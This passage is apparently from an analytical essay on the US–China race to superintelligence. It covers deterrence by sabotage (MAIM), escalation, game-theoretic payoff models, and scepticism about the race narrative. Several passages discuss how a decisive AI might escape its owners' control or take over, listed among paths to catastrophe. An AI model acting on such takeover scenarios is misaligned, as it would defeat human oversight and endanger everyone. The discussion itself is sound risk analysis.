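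Some critics of MAIM would encourage states to protect their AI industries from attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the industry more resilient. Mazarr also recommends concealing, dispersing and defending it, so that no one could hope to gain from a first strike. A supporter of MAIM would see some of these measures as preparations for a bid for dominance, and might even threaten to attack a large underground data centre while it was under construction. This is a fairly pure security dilemma, because a state that only wants to survive an attack would build the same defences as one that wants to win the race.

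### Doubtful effect of cyberattacks

The covert half of the illustration depends on cyberattacks as the cheap option, but Abecassis doubts that they would do much. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is a poor precedent for attacks on hardware. By his account, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to several organisations, and operators could limit the damage by switching it off.

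Delaney suggests a different way covert attacks could matter. If China had tampered with American models, or merely claimed to have done so, the US armed forces might not trust those models with military work, in which case America's advantage would not be decisive. But this would work only while the Americans couldn't check their systems, and it wouldn't reduce the danger of losing control of them.

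Otherwise, the main argument for cyberattacks is that delaying a rival is worthwhile. Judging by the earlier arithmetic, that depends on how long the lead is.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be a more serious provocation. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States could encourage them to do so by promising massive retaliation in advance.

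A state facing domination still has something to lose by attacking, though people sometimes argue otherwise. Suppose nuclear war would be exactly as bad for the attacker as domination, and that an attack leads to war with probability *e* but does the attacker no other harm. Then *C* equals *e* × *L*, so *L* cancels out of the test and attacking makes sense only if *q* × *r* is greater than *e*. For the open strike above, the chance of nuclear war would have to be below 30 percent. Enormous stakes make a risky attack attractive only if the expected harm from attacking doesn't grow along with them.

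Supporters of MAIM rely on the ladder to keep *e* small. States already launch cyberattacks on each other without going to war, and Delaney expects China to start with these and leave time for negotiation. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the saboteur would not be the aggressor and that the phrase describes the pursuit of total dominance much better. They expect norms to change, as happened with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

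Norms may well change, but both sides have to share the new one. If China strikes a data centre in what it considers self-defence and the United States considers the attack unprovoked, escalation could lead straight to war.

### Pressure to strike early

Under MAD, each side could safely wait, because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this, because a state that waits too long may find that its rival has superintelligence and can block any attack. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry, one to finish its project and the other to strike.

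Waiting gives a government better information but a worse chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *q* is 0.5 today, *r*, the probability that covert interference works, is 0.2, and *L* is 100. The benefit of interfering is then 10. In six months the government may be far surer of the danger, with *q* at 0.9, but the rival's better defences may have cut *r* to 0.05, which reduces the benefit to 4.5. A government that reasons this way will strike while it is still unsure that there is anything to stop. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

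This seems to be the most serious objection, and Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the danger. They say any race to superintelligence would create it, and that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. In their view, MAIM at least gives governments a reason to talk, set limits and accept inspections. That could help if inspections were in place before a crisis, but threats made before then could make an early strike more likely.

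Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and stay roughly level in the technology. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so a state would never reach a single moment when it had to attack or submit. He admits that promises alone would not be enough between governments that trust each other so little, and that what leaders believe matters at least as much as what is true. His plan is less confrontational than MAIM, but it depends on leaders sharing his view that the transition will be gradual.

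### How likely the whole sequence is

In December 2025 Delaney estimated probabilities for three steps in the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by at least six months. If they did, he put the chance of the United States backing down at 60 percent. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of them happen.

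By this analyst's guesses, China sabotages the American project effectively in 42 percent of cases, but in 17 percent of all cases the United States carries on regardless, which the final figure doesn't show. For roughly every three cases in which MAIM restrains the leader, there are two in which the attacks do serious damage and the leader refuses to yield. Much of the danger lies in those cases, though not all of them would end in war.

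Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether anyone should want MAIM. Someone who thinks making AI safe will take many years may accept some risk of war in exchange for a slowdown, while someone who fears nuclear war above all may not. A supporter of MAIM would want data centres far from cities and security that is not too good, whereas a supporter of racing would want fortified data centres and a firm promise to retaliate. Both have reason to fund better ways of checking what a rival is doing.

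### Wang's essay of November 2026

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November 2026. He wrote that humanity's choices over the next year would have great consequences. He was responding to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof, according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*.

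Wang thinks AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, but still lacks specialist know-how, practical set-up and experiments. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he considers AI research much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so he expects AI to automate it soon. If he is right, the world is close to automated AI research, which he and his co-authors wanted states to deter.

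However, the essay passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* emphasise Wang's doubt that people could control unlimited self-improvement by AI, and his criticism of the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. He asks companies to depart from their "default path". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang hinted at no alternative and did not say that Meta would slow down.

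None of the passages in these four accounts mentions sabotage or deterrence, so they don't show that Wang has changed his mind about MAIM. They do show him looking to the companies for restraint, whereas in the 2025 paper restraint came mainly from rival states. He came closest to a concrete proposal in a follow-up post the next day, when he said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to let AI improve itself. If the Chinese government feared self-improving American AI, it might welcome this, but it would still need a way to find out what the computers were doing.

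## The case that racing defeats itself

Advocates of racing and supporters of MAIM both think the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument but conclude that racing is a mistake even for the winner.

### What a racer has to assume

A government has to assume two things for racing to make sense. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. The owner's military power would have to grow too quickly for other states to keep up, and its new weapons would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, rivals could build similar systems or stop the project before it was finished.

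The other assumption is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to hurry. On this view, states race because they fear coming second, not because they want conquest.

### War and loss of control

A racing state first has to avoid war with a rival that has reasoned the same way. Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which it could do so without serious risk, and each weakens the case for racing. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing. It might not know how close the project is to success, but a project this large is very hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the two sides are nearly level and neither can spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a long American lead to provide that time, but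 China would then know that it was going to lose.

Security creates a similar problem. The leading state loses its lead if spies can steal its research, but keeping them out gives the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly used military force. This is weak evidence, because the players' decisions didn't put lives at risk.

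The second danger is loss of control. They take no position on how likely it is, but argue that the risk is greater if superintelligence is decisive. A system that can defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's too. To be decisive, it would also have to outclass the second-best AI in the world. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to do that, and methods of control that worked on one version might fail on the next.

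The racing state therefore needs progress to be too fast for its rivals to match but slow enough for its own engineers to keep up with. Katzke and Futerman haven't shown that this is impossible, but a national strategy that depends on it has little room for error.

Even perfect control would leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways that AI could kill 100 million people or do something comparably bad:

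- AI systems with unintended aims take over.
- Whoever controls the AI misuses it.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller shocks overwhelms society.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer have any real power.

If each of the five dangers had a 5 percent chance of happening (an invented figure), independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intended, would remove only the first danger and reduce the total to about 19 percent. The other four depend largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which better machine learning can't speed up much. A race leaves less time for this work and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less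 useful in a race, because a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that it should.

### Power at home

Even if a state avoids war and keeps control of its system, somebody within the state commands that system, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services. An advantage that works against foreign armies also works against everyone at home, so a coup becomes much easier. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, provided that the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would.

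Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers can refuse an illegal order. Choosing those principles is a job for political philosophers and the public as well as engineers, and a hurried, secret project leaves little room for that work. They aren't sure any design would be enough, and if nothing can limit this much power, the best citizens can hope for may be a benevolent despot.

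Better technical control might make this danger worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover could be a reason to worry more about misuse. Someone who wants to seize power would find an obedient system more useful than one that might turn on its owner. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could produce "internal dictators". They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes a US government that cares about safety, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

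All this gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not stop their government from starting one. Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single actor that fears the collapse of its political system, but the officials who would hold the new power may not share that fear. Cancelling a government project also wouldn't solve the problem if a private company then built the same system.

### Two kinds of dilemma

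A race can be bad for everyone and still be hard to avoid. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. If an AI race works like this, each state races even when it knows the other will hold back.

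Katzke and Futerman think the better model is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. They assign the United States and China the following payoffs.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

(In their own table, the two unequal pairs fit the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the payoffs here carry labels.)

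If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each side does best by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both race. If racing alone gave a state 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would race whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1.

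In a trust dilemma with these payoffs, the United States does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring of an agreement could work even if it were far from perfect.

But their table makes holding back alone only one point worse than a race, and they say elsewhere that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. If holding back alone is worth −20 instead of 0, the United States needs to be about 72 percent confident that China will also hold back. The game is still a trust dilemma, but cooperation requires much more trust.

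### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that can be a prisoner's dilemma but need not be one. Two countries each choose between a careful approach to AGI and a rushed one. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either country rushes, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

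The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by rushing while its rival is careful. If *c* is larger than this gain, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from rushing is then 0.3 × 80, or 24, so which game the countries are in depends on whether the danger, *c*, is larger or smaller than 24.

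| What one country gets | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It rushes alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both rush | 50 | 20 |
| It is careful alone | 26 | −4 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |

The two papers differ on whether a state gains more by racing against a restrained rival than it would from mutual restraint. If it does, both states race, but restraint can last if the danger makes racing alone the worse choice. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think the danger is great, but neither paper measures it.

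The comparison is harder to settle if superintelligence is decisive. In RAND's model, the loser still benefits from the winner's technology. If the winner dominated the loser instead, *B* might be −100, and *c* would have to exceed 60 to make restraint stable. A decisive superintelligence therefore makes racing both more tempting and more dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman have to show that the danger grows more than the temptation.

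Restraint also means different things in the two papers. In RAND's model, one country always builds AGI, so a careful country can still come second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, states that hold back don't build superintelligence, and no state dominates another. That makes mutual restraint more attractive, but it also means a state that cheats has no competition.

The temptation to cheat depends on what the state wants. Suppose it values world dominance at 100 and disaster at −100, and that racing alone brings disaster with probability *k* and dominance otherwise. Racing alone then has an expected value of 100 − 200*k*. A state that values its present security at 90 will hold back if *k* is above 5 percent, but one that values it at 60 will race unless *k* is above 20 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that states care mainly about survival, because an ambitious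 government would accept much more danger.

### When the choice comes up repeatedly

A second version of RAND's game accounts for the fact that governments can revise their AI policies as they go. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. When *c* is 10, rushing alone beats mutual care by 14 when AGI arrives. If each country has to pick one approach and keep to it, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield only about 1.6 more per round than rushing alone to make up the difference. At a 50 percent chance, it has to yield 14 more per round.

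A country that can change course may also threaten to rush forever if its rival cheats once. The threat helps sustain restraint while AGI is distant, but weakens as AGI approaches because less time remains to carry it out. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

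### A more cautious version

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reach a trust dilemma, but in more steps. They start with the payoffs as the racers see them and revise them as the argument proceeds. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
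| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| First place may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing alone no longer pays more |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

At the second stage, they have accepted that coming first is decisive and that racing is very dangerous, but each state still does better by racing. On their numbers, anyone who rejects racing must also doubt that coming first is decisive or expect cooperation to bring large benefits.

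However, they count the added danger only when both states race. Katzke and Futerman think a state racing alone can also lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If that reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, the second stage would already be a trust dilemma. They seem right about loss of control, although a state with no competitor could at least go more slowly.

### Being overtaken

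At most one country can win a race, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it might not be the United States. That possibility counts against racing even if its advocates are right about the value of winning. They don't think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence now, and they fear that the United States could provoke it into a race and then lose.

They state this danger briefly and without numbers, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose neither country is racing and the United States has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first, because its companies are ahead. A crash programme would raise this to 90 percent if China ignored it. If China responded with its own crash programme, the American chance would fall to 60 percent. The United States would then have paid for a race, accepted its dangers and doubled China's chance of winning. On these figures,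 the programme lowers the American chance overall if China is more than one-third likely to respond. RAND's game leaves this possibility out because its two countries are identical, so each has an even chance whether both rush or neither does.

China might well respond to an American race by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such a race could convince China's leaders that they must compete to avoid domination, and that mutual restraint is hopeless even if it is still possible. Spies could also help China catch up. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

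If China is already going as fast as it can, an American programme has little left to provoke, although China could still win.

### If the rival races anyway

Racers have a strong reply. If the more careful side holds back, the less careful side builds superintelligence first, and everyone has to live with the result. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this reasoning, which it attributes to Aschenbrenner and another writer, Hunter Ash. It quotes a passage that reads, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

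An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how the reply can succeed. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead, even though it is accepting a 10 percent risk to all of humanity. It would stop if an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

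RAND's model gives more support to racing. Once one country rushes, both face the danger *c* whatever the other does, so *c* doesn't affect whether the other should rush too. When *c* is 40, for example, a country facing a rushing rival gets −4 if it stays careful and 20 if it rushes. If the danger were ten times worse, both figures would fall by the same amount and rushing would still be better.

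This result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. A second racer probably would add to it, since each side would push the other to hurry, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game. In the same example, if the second racer added more than 24 to the cost, a careful country would do better to stay careful even while its rival rushed.

The racers' reply also assumes that the rival is likely to race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain of this, because they think no state can be. If the rival has not yet decided whether to race, racing may bring about what the racers fear. The reply is therefore a much better reason not to stop alone in the middle of a race than to start one.

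The careful side must also stay careful while it races. If it drops its precautions to win, its victory is no safer for the world than its rival's would be, though it may still prefer to be the winner.

Finally, racing has to be better than a state's other options. The state could offer to hold back for as long as its rival does, or threaten to interfere with the rival's project. Frelinger and Mueller offer their resilience plan as an alternative to both winning the race and slowing it down, and would add ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons adversaries develop. That would be sensible against a rival with a modest advantage, but it would fail against the kind of superintelligence the racers expect, one that could overcome every countermeasure.

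## The case that the race rests on unproven premises

Katzke and Futerman accepted, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence could dominate all the others. Sceptics want evidence for that premise. They can agree that AI is enormously important and still deny that there is a point at which one state wins, that China is racing to reach it, or that coming second would be a catastrophe.

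Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in Lawfare that military AI will keep accumulating dangerous capabilities, with no point at which anyone has won, and that competitors soon copy what the leader learns. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise criticises the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

### Broad use and first invention

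The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives this view a historical basis in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. They make a country much richer only after many firms have reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. Ding argues that a head start in invention counts for little over so long a period, and that the country with the widest use, or diffusion, of the technology pulls ahead.

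One of his cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany looked like the coming economic leader because its firms led the newest science-based industries and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Britain had pioneered precision machine tools, such as Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe of about 1800. But American manufacturers used machine tools in one industry after another, making interchangeable parts first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. The British government bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield in the 1850s, but other British industries were much slower to change.

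Ding attributes the difference mainly to skills. American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws, so factories could easily adopt methods that worked elsewhere. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in 1870 was about 30 percent higher in Britain than in the United States. By 1913, on his estimates, the United States was ahead, and Germany was still well behind both.

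The United States also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, so its engineers were only part of the reason for its success. Still, the German example shows that a country can dominate the most advanced industry of its day without becoming the richest. On this view, having more hospitals, factories and government offices that use AI well matters more than training the best AI model in a given month. Ding and Allan Dafoe have made a similar argument about armies, which took a long time to adopt electricity.

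An intelligence explosion would be a serious problem for Ding's theory, because people did all the adapting in his cases. If AI could redesign the factories and build the robots to run them, decades of delay might shrink to a few years. Ding's book is also about long-run economic power, so it is a poor guide to a sudden attack with a new weapon.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise delay even more. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society, but they expect this to take decades, with people staying in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the slow process of organisations changing to use them. American factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first central power station, because owners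 had to rebuild their workshops around many small motors instead of one big steam engine.

A sudden jump in what AI models can do would not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since their main claims concern the steps that follow invention. They would be wrong if AI could bypass those steps, for instance by acting through computers whose owners never chose to use it. They think people can prevent this by limiting the power they give AI systems, however capable those systems become. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will reply that this assumes people could control such systems.

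Scott Alexander made a shorter version of the case in "Most Technologies Aren't Races", a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Electricity, cars and computers changed the world, but he doubts that the country that got each one first gained lasting dominance. He makes exceptions for nuclear weapons and for AI that improves itself very fast. Being first to build such AI could matter a great deal, but only to a country that could control it.

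Several of his readers disagreed. One argued that all three had been races and that losing them hurt. The United States led in cars from about 1900 to the 1960s, and in the Second World War its army had more trucks than horses, unlike Germany's. Others answered that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so an early lead in car technology would hardly have saved it. Germany did have that early lead, since Karl Benz patented his motor car there in 1886. The example therefore supports Ding, but it also shows that an advantage lasting only decades can help decide a war.

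In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Sebastian Mallaby calls it a delusion to think that nobody could ever catch whoever first set off an intelligence explosion. An economy needs data centres and electricity before it can use a model widely, and every company that adopts one has to settle what it may do with customers' data and who is liable if something goes wrong. He doesn't believe that even a very intelligent model could remove these obstacles.

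Mallaby concedes less than Alexander, but one of his worries weakens his argument. He thinks Anthropic's model Mythos could bring down much of the internet and the financial system if criminals got hold of it. He expects China to have an equivalent within 8 to 15 months and to make it freely available. Neither criminals nor military hackers would need customers' consent or a national network of data centres to use such a model. Slow adoption may keep a rival from racing ahead economically, but it offers much less protection against a cyberattack, which is one of the ways Aschenbrenner thought a short lead might be decisive.

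If the outcome depends on how widely countries use AI, they will still compete, but skipping safety tests to save three months would make little sense. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are already becoming a cheap commodity. By its account, a batch of Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year performed within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price.

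It isn't clear whether the United States or China leads in using AI. Mallaby came back from China impressed by practical applications, such as cameras and a robot that service high-speed trains. But according to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, the United States is well ahead. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek's model lacked the information systems to supply it with data.

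### Who gains from the story

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh challenges the premise about rivalry. He traced the story of a US–China race through speeches, news reports, policy papers and company statements from 2017 onwards, and compared it with China's plans, regulations and investments.

ZDNet Korea's *AGI 경쟁은 허구…AI 군비 경쟁론, 위험한 질주 부추긴다* summarises his findings. Western writers relied too heavily on a few dramatic remarks by Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. Translators described the aims of China's 2017 AI plan as "dominance", and commentators read a military meaning into Xi Jinping's phrase about seizing the high ground in AI, when Xi was talking about modernising industry. American companies complained that China was racing ahead without rules, although China has regulated generative AI strictly since 2023, and a government review delayed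 the launch of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot.

Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign of Chinese funding or institutions on the scale of a Manhattan Project. He concluded, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race to AGI does exist, but mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

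In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim followed this with "When the Chips Are Down", a study of how the technology industry has used the story. It compares companies' testimony, advertisements and lobbying with the policies, contracts and appointments that followed. One of the four describes the results in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Some technology companies' warnings about China have looked self-serving. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors when they questioned him over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 action plan mention China more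 than 30 times and use it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar appeals to competition in the comments from Anthropic and Google.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies, so a government that wants to win still has to decide whether to sell chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up, whereas Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is closer to Ding's idea of diffusion than to Aschenbrenner's of conquest.

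Companies are one source of the race narrative, but the literature review *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces it largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as key to national security. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, describes how American concern about misuse of advanced AI in general became concern about China in particular after 2021.

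A motive to exaggerate makes a speaker's claim weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese race 90 percent of the time if China were racing and 80 percent of the time if it were not (invented figures). Someone who put the chance of a race at 50 percent before the warning should raise it to only about 53 percent afterward. The warning is nearly useless as evidence, but it gives no reason to think that China is not racing.

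Motives are also hard to judge. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the story sincerely believe it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may be profiting from the alarm, or he may simply be investing according to his beliefs. Critics have financial ties too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also financed two of the research institutes whose influence on US policy it describes.

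These studies are most useful on rivalry, because they compare what Americans say about China with what China has published and done. Ó hÉigeartaigh also calls decisive advantage a fiction, but that claim depends on what a superintelligence could do, which nobody can learn from speeches.

### The missile gap and the self-fulfilling race

The best-known precedent for a race driven by a false belief is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that in 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 missiles and the Americans 70, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

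From August 1960, American satellites photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers that could reach the United States at between 10 and 25. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, six submarines carrying another 96 missiles, and about 600 heavy bombers, so the gap was in America's favour.

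Kennedy had already sped up the missile programmes and did not cancel them. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his country's weakness. After the crisis that followed, the Soviets built so many intercontinental missiles that they passed the American total around 1970. They would surely have built some in any case, but the American build-up gave them a strong reason to build more.

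The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new missiles, contributed to the error by making higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages.

An imaginary gap in AI could last longer than the imaginary missile gap did. Satellites eventually let the Americans count Soviet launchers, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities in the same way, and the available tests are imprecise.

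In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. According to a 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

There are small signs of this in China. The US action plan, whose first line declares a race for "global dominance", came out a few days before an AI conference opened in Shanghai in July 2025. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Such people lose influence at home when American officials announce their intent to dominate. But one participant's remark is thin evidence, and it doesn't show that China has changed its plans.

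The self-fulfilling race is also a problem for sceptics. If talk of a race starts one, the claim that there is no race becomes false, and pointing out that the race began with a mistake won't end it. Even so, the states might be racing for a decisive advantage that neither will ever get.

### How believers in the race reply

Those who believe China is racing can most easily reply that governments hide their most important projects. American public documents in 1943 did not mention the Manhattan Project, so the absence of superintelligence from China's published plans proves little.

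But secret projects leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A Chinese crash programme would need to concentrate a great deal of computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to do so. Its electricity use would also be hard to hide, as the Harrises said of an American project.

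Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. One of Alexander's readers suggested that Saddam Hussein fell largely because he hid his weapons programmes so well that outsiders assumed the worst. Fear of a hidden advantage may persist whatever the evidence. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up. Qian asked several people there how large a lead would let the United States slow down, and none had a clear answer.

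Believers also say that by the time there is proof, it may be too late to act. The scientists who urged the United States to study an atomic bomb in 1939 had no proof that Germany would build one, and waiting for proof would have been foolish. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but make a related point against Fearon, who doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

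The end of the German story gives less support to believers in the race. By late 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. A government that starts a race without proof should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

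The hardest reply to dismiss is that racing is a form of insurance, like insuring a house against fire. Suppose there is only a 2 percent chance that China will gain a decisive advantage if the United States doesn't race, and that racing would cut that chance to 1 percent. If such a defeat would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, racing is worth up to 10 units, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

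However, an American race could increase the risk it is meant to insure against, unlike a fire-insurance premium. If it provoked China into racing and raised the original 2 percent to 5, halving that would leave 2.5 percent, which is worse than doing nothing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that believers commonly avoid this problem by assuming that China would race whatever the United States did. But that assumption is the premise about rivalry, which the insurance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

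Unlike insurance, racing creates dangers of its own. If racing added more than one percentage point to the chance of something equally bad, such as losing control of AI, it would do more harm than good. The size of the loss doesn't strengthen the case for racing, because it is the same on both sides. The case then depends on differences of a percentage point or so between probabilities that nobody can estimate nearly that precisely.

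The insurance argument is much stronger for cheaper precautions that wouldn't alarm a rival, such as gathering intelligence on Chinese projects and protecting power grids from cyberattack. The argument justifies a race only if a decisive advantage is likely enough to outweigh the danger that racing adds.

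## Would the first state gain a lasting decisive advantage?

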